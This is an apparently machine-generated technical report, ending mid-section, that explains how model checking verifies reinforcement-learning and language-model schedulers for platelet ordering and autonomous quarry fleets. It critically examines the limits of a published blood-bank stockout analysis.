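# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning schedulers in safety-critical supply chains: what model checking can and cannot guarantee

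## How a learned scheduler becomes a model that can be checked

A supply-chain scheduler is a rule that decides what to order, move or process next. It might decide how many units of blood a hospital requests tonight, which van takes which delivery, or which job goes on which machine. Reinforcement learning (RL) produces such a rule by trial and error, instead of having an engineer write it by hand. Model checking, a branch of formal verification, is an automatic way to test a system against a requirement. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and states the requirement in a precise logical language. A program called a model checker then examines every behaviour the model allows and either confirms the requirement or returns a behaviour that breaks it. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field, and computer hardware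 remains its most common application.

Training a scheduler produces a neural network, a long list of numerical weights that turns a description of the warehouse into an order quantity. Model checking works on states and the steps between them, so the network has to be converted before it can be checked. The conversion is simple in principle, but it determines what any later guarantee means.

### What the scheduler decides, and how it learns

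Platelets, the blood cells that start clotting, show why an ordering rule can matter to a patient. They keep for five to seven days at room temperature, and blood services often run short of them yet waste up to 30% of units, according to *Therapeutic use of cold-stored platelets in humans*, the protocol for a systematic review. In southwestern Uganda, most caregivers interviewed for *Caregivers’ and healthcare providers’ perceptions of blood availability, safety, and acceptability* recalled cancer patients missing transfusions because of blood shortages, and caregivers attributed some deaths to this. Health workers there blamed a heavy reliance on school-age donors, who are unavailable during the holidays, so better ordering would not have fixed that shortage. But a shortage caused by poor ordering would harm patients in the same way.

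Medicines pose a milder form of the same problem. Omar Ahmed, an executive at the device maker BD, told Buntz (2026), in *Inside BD's plan to forecast hospital drug demand with AI*, that a hospital which overcorrects for expired stock can leave clinicians facing an empty dispensing cabinet. Hospitals can respond by holding more stock, as a pharmacy director in Becker's Hospital Review's *The pharmacy strategy that helped avoid 512 drug stockouts* describes doing for high-risk drugs, now that dozens of shortages occur at once. Extra stock of a product that expires within a week soon becomes waste, so the quantity and timing of each order matter more.

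RL searches for good order quantities by simulating many days. In the platelet set-up in *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the learning program receives the weekday, the pending orders and the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life, then picks a quantity to order. Simulated demand then arrives, and the program incurs a penalty for each unit that expires and each unit of demand that the stock cannot meet. Over thousands of simulated episodes, it adjusts the weights of a neural network to reduce the total penalty. In general, RL maximises the expected value of the sum of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps t, where r is the reward for taking action a in state s (here the negative of the penalty) and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

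Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. A policy is opaque if people can see which actions it picks but not why, as with almost any neural network.

Training maximises average total reward, but a safety requirement is usually not about an average. A policy can run short every Friday and still score well over the week if it does well enough on the other days. Gross argues that penalties are often too blunt for complex safety requirements. Raising the penalty for shortages helps, but a blood bank still cannot read its probability of running out this month from the training score, so that probability has to be calculated separately.

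### Learned policies in live supply chains

Most RL research stays in simulators. *Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes researchers who want to solve a particular simulator from those who use one as a proxy for learning in deployment, and argues that simulators are so common that the difference can be hard to see. One warehouse study, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), uses a simulator to test a learned rule for sending totes, the bins that carry goods, to human and robotic stations. The simulator tracks station capacity and the state of the floor but omits low-level physical detail. The results show how the rule performs in the simulator and may also indicate how it would perform in a real warehouse.

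The best-documented live case is Alibaba's. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a policy that by October 2025 set replenishment for every product that the company itself stocks and sells on its Tmall platform: over 100,000 products across about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs. The network does not output an order directly. It outputs coefficients on recent and forecast demand, which together give a target level, and the order is

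order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

Inventory theorists call this form "base stock". It makes individual decisions easier to interpret, but a large network still produces the target. The company scaled its networks to up to billions of parameters.

The evidence that the policy works is uneven. In a July 2024 pilot on 10% of imported products, the average time a unit sat in stock fell by 9.53 days relative to the other 90%, and the stockout rate fell by 0.83%. The pilot probably overstates the policy's benefit, because Alibaba picked those products for doing badly, and such products tend to recover somewhat on their own. After the main rollout in April 2025, the company made a more believable comparison by simulating its old algorithm on that month's order timings and delivery delays. Stock turned over one day faster than in the simulation for imported goods and two days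 faster for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts.

JD.com, another Chinese retailer, has published a shorter trial in *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The company ran an RL-tuned network on 331 products, mostly snacks and pastries, for a month from 1 September 2025. Compared with the existing algorithm, in-stock rates rose by 2.29% and holding costs fell by about 30%. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon has adopted a related method. Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) have also applied deep RL to classical inventory problems, including perishable stock, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. These cases still look like exceptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Alibaba's deployment as different in kind from the benchmark literature, in which deep RL matches strong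 heuristics on some classic inventory problems only after extensive tuning.

The published record is thinner for blood and medicines. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* calls the healthcare supply chain a "relatively nascent" area for RL and tabulates ten studies, including work on platelet stocks, malaria medicine and ventilator production. Gross surveyed RL for inventory and found that earlier studies judged their policies only by simulated cost. A hospital could run a learned policy without publishing anything about it. Sierra Leone uses a different kind of system at national scale to allocate more than 70 essential medical products. Its software forecasts demand with machine learning, then computes an efficient split of the national stock. Officials can override every recommendation, according to ETV Bharat's *How Low-Cost AI Is Transforming Healthcare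 Logistics* (2026).

Both Chinese retailers report averages, which are a reasonable measure for selling snacks, but a blood bank needs to know how likely it is to run out. The supply-chain literature has very little on that risk. Gross presents his March 2026 platelet study as the first formal safety analysis of an RL inventory policy; by his account, earlier verification work covered games, job scheduling and clinical treatment. Some of the evidence on how well the methods work therefore has to come from other kinds of scheduling, and whether it applies to an ordering problem has to be judged case by case. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) see the lack of rigorous guarantees as what still limits RL in high-stakes settings generally.

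### A shelf with room for two units

In a small example, a shelf holds at most two units of a medicine and starts full. Each day, either one patient needs a unit or nobody does, with equal probability. The pharmacist orders in the morning, and the delivery comes in the evening, after that day's demand. The stock is the number of units on the shelf each morning, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

A transition system consists of a set of states, the states it can start in, and the possible steps from one state to another. In the shelf example, the states are the three possible counts, the starting state is 2, and there is a step from 2 to 1 because one unit can leave in a day. A transition system does not record how likely a step is or who chose it.

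A Markov decision process (MDP) adds both. In each state somebody chooses an action, and chance then picks the next state with known probabilities. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the model checker Storm, define an MDP as a finite set of states S with an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions, a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ under action a, and labels that mark states with facts such as "empty". On the shelf the action is the number of units to order, up to the free space. If the stock is s, the order a and the demand d, the next morning's stock is

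s′ = max(s − d, 0) + a.

The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything else that affects what happens next. If deliveries took two days, the state would also have to include the units in transit.

A policy, often called a "scheduler" in model checking, chooses among the actions available at each stock level. The shelf allows one action at stock 2, two at stock 1 and three at stock 0, so there are six policies that look only at the current count. This example needs only two of them. Policy A orders one unit whenever stock is below 2, and policy B orders one unit only when the shelf is empty.

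| Stock this morning | A orders | Next morning under A (demand 0 / demand 1) | B orders | Next morning under B (demand 0 / demand 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 / 1 | 0 | 2 / 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |

Once the policy π is fixed, each state determines the order, and only the resulting change in stock is random. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, called the induced chain, which moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). Each half of the table shows one such chain. A line of code and a network with a billion weights induce the same chain if they return the same order in every state.

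Under policy A, the chain starts at 2 and moves only between 2 and 1, so it never uses the bottom row of the table and the shelf is never empty. Under policy B, two consecutive days of demand take the stock from 2 to 1 to 0, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

### Two shapes of counterexample

"The shelf is never empty" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to show a violation. For policy B, that run is 2, 1, 0, which can be replayed day by day to confirm the violation. To prove a safety property of a finite model, the checker explores every state reachable from the starting state and finds no bad one. Policy A has two reachable states to check.

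A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that after every dip the shelf is eventually full again. Only an infinite run can violate it, because a shelf that has stood at one unit for a month may still fill up tomorrow. A search can nevertheless find violations in a finite system, because an infinite run through finitely many states must revisit one of them. A counterexample is therefore a finite path into a loop that contains no good state and that the system can repeat forever. If the good thing has to happen only once, the path into the loop must avoid good states as well. Policy B has such a loop. Once stock has fallen to 1, it alternates between 1 and 0, or stays put, and never returns to 2.

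Policy A contains one too. If a patient comes every day, one unit leaves and one arrives, so the stock stays at 1 forever. The shelf under policy A therefore violates the liveness property when modelled as a transition system, but satisfies it with probability 1 when modelled as a Markov chain, because the chance of n days of demand in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. Which result to trust depends on whether patient demand really behaves like a coin toss, which can't be determined mathematically.

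In practice, requirements have deadlines, and adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Full again within seven days of falling to 1" has a finite counterexample of seven consecutive days of demand, which has probability 1/128 under policy A.

### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic gives these requirements an exact notation. Its three main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always φ", written □φ, means that φ holds in every state of a run. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, means that φ holds in at least one state, so "always stocked" fails exactly when "eventually empty" holds. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before it. "The shelf is full until the policy orders" has probability 1 under policy A, which orders as soon as a unit is gone. It has probability 0 under policy B, because the stock drops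 to 1 and no order follows.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a probability bound to such a formula. Gross's example for the blood bank is P≤0.05(◇≤200 empty), which holds when the probability of running out within 200 steps is at most 5%. Replacing the bound with a question mark, P=?(◇≤200 empty), makes the model checker compute the probability to within numerical precision.

The number of steps in such a formula matters as much as the percentage, so a supplier who quotes a small stockout probability without its horizon tells the buyer very little. For policy B, the probability of an empty shelf within k days is 1 − (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is 1/4 for two days, 1/2 for three and 15/16 for a week. So P≤0.25(◇≤2 empty) is true and P≤0.25(◇≤3 empty) is false for the same shelf and policy. With no limit on the days, the probability is 1, and the average wait for the first empty morning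 is four days.

### What every guarantee depends on

Suppose two patients sometimes come on the same day. Policy A, which has passed every safety test so far, orders nothing when the shelf is full, so both units are used and the next morning's count is 0. If such days have probability q, the shelf is empty after the first day with probability q. Because quiet days keep bringing the stock back to 2, the shelf will eventually be empty with probability 1, however small q is. The policy hasn't changed, and the earlier proof was correct, but it assumed that demand never exceeds one unit a day.

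Every verdict of a model checker has the form M^π ⊨ φ, which means that the model M, under the policy π, satisfies the property φ. Changing any of the three voids the verdict until someone reruns the check.

Xie and colleagues report that Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering policy every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. Each retraining yields a new π, so a company in that position would need verification that finishes well within six weeks and does not require a specialist each time.

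A model can be wrong even if nobody has altered it. Xie and colleagues train on a simplified model in which every delivery takes a fixed number of days, and they warn that the resulting policy may not keep enough stock on hand when delivery times are highly random. They also find that the simplification has helped in practice, because a simpler model makes training better. That is a fair argument for average turnover but a weaker one for a guarantee, because a verification model with the same simplification would contain no late deliveries and would therefore miss any stockout that occurs only when a delivery is late.

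The property is the easiest of the three to get wrong without noticing. When policy A starts the day with one unit and a patient uses it, the shelf is empty until the evening delivery, but it is never empty at the morning count. If the hospital needs a unit available at all times, then "never empty" as defined above is the wrong formula, and policy A violates the right one even when demand is at most one.

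Verification can be made independent of the policy. As Volk and colleagues explain, the standard queries of a probabilistic model checker check whether a bound holds for every policy of an MDP. A property that passes holds for any learned scheduler, retrained or not. However, few useful properties pass, because the policies include one that never orders anything. In the shelf example, "stock never exceeds two" passes but "never empty" fails.

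### Three kinds of access to an opaque policy

How much of this anyone can carry out depends on what the owner of the policy allows.

The most direct method uses only the policy's chosen actions and ignores the network's internal reasoning. A program starts in the initial state, queries the policy for its action there, adds every next state that has positive probability, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Gross's tool builds the induced chain this way. Two queries are enough for policy A. But the program must query every reachable state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of products and shelf lives in the model (state explosion). Ten independent shelves of this size already have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. The policy must also stay fixed during the check, because if it keeps learning, the finished chain will not describe any policy that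 ever ran.

With access to the weights, a verifier can check a whole region of inputs at once, even if it contains infinitely many. Marzari and colleagues define the task as taking a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and searching for an x in X with f(x) in Y. One property that can be checked this way is "never order zero when stock is 1", which policy A satisfies and policy B does not. The check makes no assumption about demand, so it cannot show what happens over several days. When demand can be 2, policy A still passes even though the shelf runs out. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can look sound at every step and still violate safety through errors that build up over a long run.

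Sometimes neither is available. A hospital that buys ordering as a service from an outside firm may see only each proposed order as it arrives. It can still check whether a property holds for every policy of the MDP, or install a shield, a separately computed component that blocks or replaces any action from which safety could no longer be ensured. Both approaches need a model of stock and demand, which the hospital will have to build itself.

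## A blood bank: checking every reachable state of a platelet-ordering policy

A program can compute the probability that a blood bank runs out of platelets even if it can only query the ordering policy. Gross did this in March 2026 with COOL-MC, a tool that links RL training to the model checker Storm. Gross and three co-authors had released the tool in 2022 and tried it on grid puzzles and simplified video games. The platelet chain is small, and Gross publishes enough of the model for readers to judge whether the checked property is the one a hospital would want.

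### The model of the blood bank

The model describes a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands that must supply about 144 pools of platelets a week. Gross adapted it from earlier work by Haijema and others, such as *Blood Platelet Production* by Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk. To keep the model small, each unit in it stands for four real pools, and the shelf holds at most 30 units.

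A state consists of eight numbers: the weekday, the units in stock with one, two, three, four or five days of life left (x₁ to x₅), the pending order, and a marker for the phase of the day. Each day has two phases. In the ordering phase, the policy picks a quantity from 0 to 30, as long as stock plus order does not exceed 30. It cannot order at weekends. In the demand phase, the model samples the day's demand from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a mean between 1.75 units on Saturday and 8 on Wednesday. Gross cuts the distribution off at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

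Then, in a single transition, demand uses up the oldest units first, any units left on their last day expire, the others age by a day, and the pending order arrives as fresh stock, which becomes the new x₅. The weekday advances only in this transition, so a day takes two steps and the 200 steps in Gross's results cover 100 days. Reading them as 200 days would halve the estimated daily risk.

The adaptation drops a distinction in the Dutch work that matters to patients. Haijema and colleagues separate demand for young platelets, which comes from oncology and haematology, from demand that platelets of any age can meet. In Gross's model, every patient gets the oldest unit available, so a shelf holding only units on their last day counts as stocked even for a cancer patient.

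### Building the chain from answers alone

Gross trained the policy with the RL algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 25,000 simulated episodes of at most 100 days each. The penalty was 5 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each expired unit. The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, or roughly 140,000 weights. COOL-MC builds the induced chain with the query loop from the previous section, without using these weights directly. Starting from the initial state, it follows the policy's actions to every state they can lead to, skipping any state that no longer matters for the property.

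Suppose the bank has 12 units on a Monday morning and the policy orders 8. The only next state has the same stock, with 8 units pending. From there, each demand from 0 to 11 leads to a different Tuesday-morning state, while every demand from 12 to 20 leads to the same one, with the old stock gone and 8 fresh units on the shelf. The loop merges those nine cases into one state and adds their probabilities. When no new states appear, COOL-MC passes the chain to Storm. Gross uses the same construction for a policy that schedules bridge maintenance.

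The eight numbers could in principle take about 12.4 billion combinations of values, but most of these cannot occur. The full MDP, which allows every possible order, has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. Under the trained policy, 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions remain, a 99.7% reduction in states.

Other models shrink much less. In one of the 2022 benchmarks, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. Gross and co-authors reduced that model only from 1,077,628 states to 1,000,000, probably because chance moves the obstacles almost everywhere whatever the agent does. Transitions still fell by three quarters, which was enough for Storm to finish on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, with nearly three million states, the check failed. In the blood bank, the policy's orders largely determine which stock levels arise, so fixing the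 orders removes many states. That saving is weak evidence about a network of several blood banks, where the states multiply.

Skipping states that no longer matter also limits the result. For a stockout query, the loop can stop at the first empty shelf, so the stockout figure does not reflect how the policy orders afterwards. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes six networks that completed two passenger jobs in a simulated taxi with probability 1. Four also completed a third job with probability 1, but the other two completed it with probability 0. The two-job check missed their faults because it stopped before the states where those faults occurred.

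### The stockout figures

The property is the one from the start of this report, P=?(◇≤200 empty). Computing it takes only repeated averaging. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an empty state within k steps from state s. Then pₖ(s) = 1 if s is empty. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0 and

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′.

After 200 rounds, the value at the initial state is the answer. With 41,987 transitions, this takes about eight million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. In the 2022 benchmarks, too, building the chain took nearly all the time.

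Gross found a 2.9% probability of a stockout within 200 steps and a 1.05% probability of a full shelf, so the policy meets the requirement that the stockout probability be at most 5%. It would fail the same requirement over a long enough horizon. Gross repeated the calculation for horizons from 150 to 400 steps, and the stockout probability rose by about 11% on average for every 25 steps added. Growth in proportion to time would give about 10%, so the risk seems to build up at a fairly steady rate. If it continues at that rate, 2.9% per 200 steps (100 days) comes to about 10% a year.

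A second query measures how much warning staff would get. P=?(stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty) is the probability that the shelf empties without stock first dropping below five units. It came to 1.5%, about half of the 2.9% probability of any stockout. Gross concludes that half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline that a human could notice and the other half come from a single spike in demand.

The share of sudden stockouts is at least half and may be higher, because the "until" formula excludes any run in which stock dipped below five earlier, even if it dipped in week two, recovered fully, and then lost everything overnight in week ten. Stock can also fall by five or more units overnight without a spike in demand. If all eight units in stock are on their last day, patients use three and nothing is on order, the other five expire and the shelf is empty.

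Storm could also solve the full MDP, which gives the best result any policy could achieve. The minimum probability of a full shelf is exactly 0, but this means very little because a policy that never orders also achieves it. The minimum stockout probability is about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, which suggests that the learned policy falls far short of what is possible, even though it passes the 5% test.

It also raises the question of why the blood bank should train a network when the checker can compute a better policy. A similar question applies to a companion study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), whose hospital model is also small enough to check directly. For platelets, Gross answers that with a bigger shelf or finer age classes, the full MDP becomes intractable sooner than the chain of a single policy does. That is a fair point about real blood banks,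 since Haijema, van Dijk and Wal (2017) write in *Blood Platelet Inventory Management* that the state space is too large to solve most practical problems exactly. But the model Gross checked did not require learning.

### Patients can go without while the shelf never counts as empty

Gross's model labels a state "empty" when total stock, which excludes the pending order, is zero. The transition that serves the day's demand also adds the pending order to the stock, so the delivery is already counted when the label is checked. The published formulas therefore imply that a stocked shelf can first become empty only after a day with nothing on order, which means a Saturday, a Sunday, or a weekday on which the policy orders nothing.

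The rows below apply the published transition rules to invented stock levels. They are inferred from the encoding and do not come from Gross's results.

| Morning stock | Order | Demand | Units unserved | Units expired | Stock next morning | Label next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 6 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 10 | none |
| Saturday, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Tuesday, 12, of which 8 on their last day | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 14 | none |
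| Tuesday, 12, none on their last day | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | full |

On the Wednesday, hospitals ask for nine units and the bank has six. Three units of demand, or twelve pools, go unmet, and the ten units on order arrive too late. The next morning's stock is ten, so the run continues normally. Such a shortage need not be rare. With six units in stock on a Wednesday, the probability that demand exceeds supply is about 69%. Better labels on the morning states would not reveal the shortage, because a demand of six and a demand of nine lead to the same Thursday morning state.

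The training penalty does not have this flaw. Gross defines the expected shortage as

Σ pₖ · max(0, k − stock),

where pₖ is here the probability that demand equals k, and the formula counts the three missing units. The network thus learned to avoid one event, and the model checker then measured the probability of another.

The published minimum confirms that the "empty" label misses some shortages. Stock plus order on a Tuesday cannot exceed 30 units, which must cover demand on both Tuesday and Wednesday. If demand over the two days exceeds 30, some patients go without under any policy. Under the model's demand distribution, that happens in about one week in 100,000. Yet the minimum probability of "empty" over the whole horizon is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 30,000 times smaller. No policy could achieve that if the label caught every shortage. A policy could order a single unit each day from Monday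 to Thursday, leave most hospitals short all week, and never produce an empty shelf from Tuesday to Friday.

It is hard to tell how far the 2.9% understates the risk to patients. The label catches shelves that start the day empty, which leave somebody unserved with a probability of at least 96% on every day but Saturday, when the figure is 83%. The probability that some patient goes unserved within 100 days is therefore unlikely to be much below 2.9%, and it could be far higher. Gross reports a best average training score of −47.13 per episode. If that is the plain sum of the published penalties over 100 days, it is compatible with anything from no unserved units to about nine, out of roughly 514 that hospitals ask for in that time.

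Blood banks usually track shortages as a share of demand. *Blood platelet production with breaks*, which continues the Dutch work, reports that a simple ordering rule cut shortages at a regional blood bank from 1% to 0.1% and expired units from 20% to 1%. At Gross's volumes, the lower rates would mean about half a unit of unmet demand and five expired units per 100 days. That would give a penalty of around 8, compared with 47 for the learned policy. This comparison is rough because the two models differ, but like the comparison with the minimum, it suggests that the learned policy is mediocre.

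"Full" is even less related to waste. Since stock plus order never exceeds 30, the shelf can only be full the next morning if nobody used a unit that day and nothing expired. In the table, the Tuesday that wastes five units gets no label, while the one that wastes nothing is labelled "full". Gross describes the 1.1% as *potential* wastage, but a blood bank can't use it to estimate how many units it will throw away.

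An engineer can easily fix this by adding a yes-or-no variable that turns true in the demand transition whenever demand exceeds stock, then querying P=?(◇≤200 unserved). A second variable can do the same for expiry. Because exploration stops once the variable turns true, the chain should grow only modestly. The algorithm, the policy and the checker need no changes. They could not have flagged the problem, because Storm correctly checked the property it was given. Finding it requires someone to read the transition rules line by line and ask what the word "empty" leaves out.

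### Removing inputs and swapping orders

A blood bank manager will want to know why the policy orders what it does. Gross tries to find out by changing the policy slightly, rebuilding the chain and running the query again.

In the first test, Gross removed one input at a time by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Removing x₅, the freshest stock, raised the stockout probability by 1,048%, from 2.9% to about 33%, and removing x₄ raised it by 883%. Removing the weekday or either of the two oldest age classes lowered it by up to 30%. Removing the oldest stock had the largest effect on the full-shelf probability, raising it by 37%. Gross concludes that the policy relies on fresh stock to avoid shortages and on old stock to avoid overfilling.

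The direction of the largest effect is odd. Removing x₅ has the same effect as a permanent reading of zero fresh units, so a sensible ordering rule would order more, and stockouts should become rarer. One possible explanation is how COOL-MC handles impossible orders. Gross writes in the weight-space study that if the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. In the platelet model that action is "pr0", an order of nothing. If the platelet study used the same rule, a network that overestimated the free shelf space would order too much and receive nothing. Stockouts would then rise steeply, and the test would partly be measuring the substitution rule.

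Whether or not that is the cause here, the rule is part of what COOL-MC verifies. A hospital's software might instead trim an oversized order to fit the shelf, which would be more sensible than cancelling it, but the published probabilities would not apply to that design.

Removing the pending order from the inputs changed nothing. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to infer enough from the stock alone, but the encoding offers a simpler explanation. By the time the policy orders, yesterday's order has already arrived and is included in x₅, so the pending-order input is either zero or a copy of a number the network already receives.

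In the second test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy ordered 14 in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the change only reduced the stockout probability from 2.9% to 2.87% and the full-shelf probability from 1.05% to 1.03%. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when it has plenty of stock. That may be right, but the test is weak evidence for it. The chain may rarely visit the states where the policy orders 14, so these orders may occur on far fewer than 11.8% of days. Also, 6 units on order prevent an "empty" label the next morning as well as 14 do, so the smaller order can only affect the result days later. Repeating the test with an "unserved" variable would give stronger evidence.

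Gross also computed the average time before the policy first places an order of each size. Most sizes appear quickly. Six or seven sizes never occur (the study gives both numbers), and an order of 19 takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which is more than half a million years. A simulation of practical length would almost certainly miss that order, but the chain includes it.

### Why an unreadable policy is no obstacle

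The loop doesn't depend on how the policy computes its answers. The policy must be fixed, so that the same query always gets the same answer. It must also be memoryless, meaning that its answer depends only on the present state, so that one query per state is enough. The same loop would work for a network with a thousand layers, but each answer would take longer.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends this approach to language models used as policies. A program writes each state as a prompt, the language model replies in text, and a parser extracts an action from the reply. The policy is π(s) = O(f(I(s))), where I writes the prompt, f is the language model and O is the parser. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply. The verification result applies to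 all three parts together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs a new check.

They tested five small open language models on three toy tasks, none of them about inventory. In one task, an agent has to cross a four-by-four sheet of ice with holes in it, and it slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling in, compared with 18% for an ordinary RL policy. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but only because it stayed near the start. It had four reachable states, too few to contain a path across the ice. These scores are weak evidence about the better models released since, but with any scheduler there is a risk that a useless policy will satisfy the safety property.

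Querying the language models took the most time. Gemma 3n took 3 seconds for the 17 states of the ice task. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the same states, probably because it produces a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The 5,209 platelet states would take about a quarter of an hour at Gemma's speed and nearly two months at DeepSeek's. A blood bank that wanted to use a language model could be limited by the time per answer well before it was limited by the checker's memory.

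### Policies that randomise

PPO, the algorithm behind the platelet policy, does not actually produce a single order for each state. It produces a probability for every possible order, and during training the program draws one at random. Gross's definition of the platelet policy allows only one action per state, and as Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain, COOL-MC originally handled such policies by always taking the likeliest action. They introduced a method that keeps the randomness. It follows every action that has positive probability and weights the transitions accordingly:

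P̂(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

On the two-unit shelf from the previous section, the result can depend heavily on whether the check uses only the policy's likeliest action. Suppose that at a stock of 1 the policy orders one unit with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. If only the likeliest action counts, this is policy A, and the shelf is never empty. If the policy stays randomised, the stock falls to 0 with probability 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 each time it is at 1. The chain keeps returning to a stock of 1, so the shelf is eventually empty with probability 1.

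Gross and Spieker found a real case of this in *Crazy Climber*, a simplified video game about climbing a wall under falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its likeliest action, but 1 for the policy as trained. The two methods agreed in their other benchmarks, so the shortcut often works, but its result alone is not enough to tell when it has failed. With the full method, the *Crazy Climber* chain grew from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the time rose from about two and a half minutes to 22.

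The 2.9% figure applies to the network in deterministic mode, where it always places the same order in a given state. Software that uses the same weights but samples orders from the network's output probabilities follows a different policy, which the figure doesn't cover.

### Retraining, memory and continuous inputs

Verification results do not carry over to a retrained policy, even when retraining improves it by the usual measures. In the weight-space study, Gross had language models write and edit the weights of a small network that drives the simulated taxi. The taxi was required to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1. An edit then raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement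 dropped to 0. Another round of checking and editing restored it. A blood bank that retrains every few weeks would have to rebuild the chain each time, which is manageable for 5,209 states.

Memory is a bigger problem. If the policy also looks at demand over the past seven days, the same shelf on the same weekday can lead to different orders, so a single query per state no longer captures the policy. The standard remedy is to add the remembered values to the state. But seven days of demand, each between 0 and 20, have about 1.8 billion possible combinations, and every shelf could in principle occur with many of them. A policy that keeps a hidden summary of its whole history, as some networks do, is harder still to check, because the program would need access to that summary to identify the current state.

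The loop can't handle continuous inputs, because it lists states one at a time. Gross's model avoids this problem because platelets come in whole units, but it would arise for a policy that takes a demand forecast of 6.37 units or a delivery time in hours. An engineer can round such inputs before they reach the network and check the rounded version, but the deployed policy must then keep the same rounding.

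## A fleet of autonomous vehicles: where exhaustive checking runs out

A program can list every state of a platelet shelf because orders are whole numbers and come once a day. A fleet of vehicles is harder to check because a truck can arrive at any fraction of a second and several trucks can be moving at once. Model checkers have an elegant method for handling continuous time, but only partial solutions for handling a growing number of vehicles.

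Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark have published a series of attempts, all on an autonomous quarry that Volvo Construction Equipment provided as a case study. Wheel loaders dig up stone and tip it into trucks. The trucks take it to a primary crusher and then carry the crushed stone to a secondary crusher. A planner decides where each vehicle goes next and what it does there. In Volvo's experience, such a fleet has two to eight vehicles.

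A quarry resembles a depot whose vans share loading docks. In both, jobs must happen in a certain order, each piece of equipment serves one vehicle at a time, and job times are uncertain. But the researchers did not test a delivery fleet, so applying their vehicle counts to one is an inference.

### The quarry as a timed game

A timed automaton is a transition system with clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, a step can reset a clock to zero, and conditions on the clocks limit when a step can happen. Suppose a truck takes between three and five minutes to unload. When it starts to unload, its automaton resets a clock x to 0. The condition x ≥ 3 on the step that ends unloading stops the truck from leaving early, and the condition x ≤ 5 on the unloading state forces it to leave by minute five. Another condition lets unloading start only if the truck is full and at the crusher, and the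 crusher is free.

The truck can leave at infinitely many moments between minutes three and five. Uppaal, the model checker the researchers use, therefore stores sets of clock values, called zones, as inequalities. The zone 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 covers every moment at which unloading can end. If a second truck has its own clock y, a zone can also limit the difference between the clocks, as in 1 ≤ x − y ≤ 2. Finitely many zones cover all possible timings, so exhaustive search becomes possible again.

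A timed game also divides control between the planner and the environment. The planner controls where a truck goes and which task it starts, and the environment controls when the trip or task ends, within the stated limits. A policy (the researchers call it a strategy) wins if the vehicles reach their goal whatever the environment does. Unlike an MDP, a timed game has no probabilities, so a proof holds for every distribution of unloading times between three and five minutes, but not if a jammed crusher makes unloading take ten minutes.

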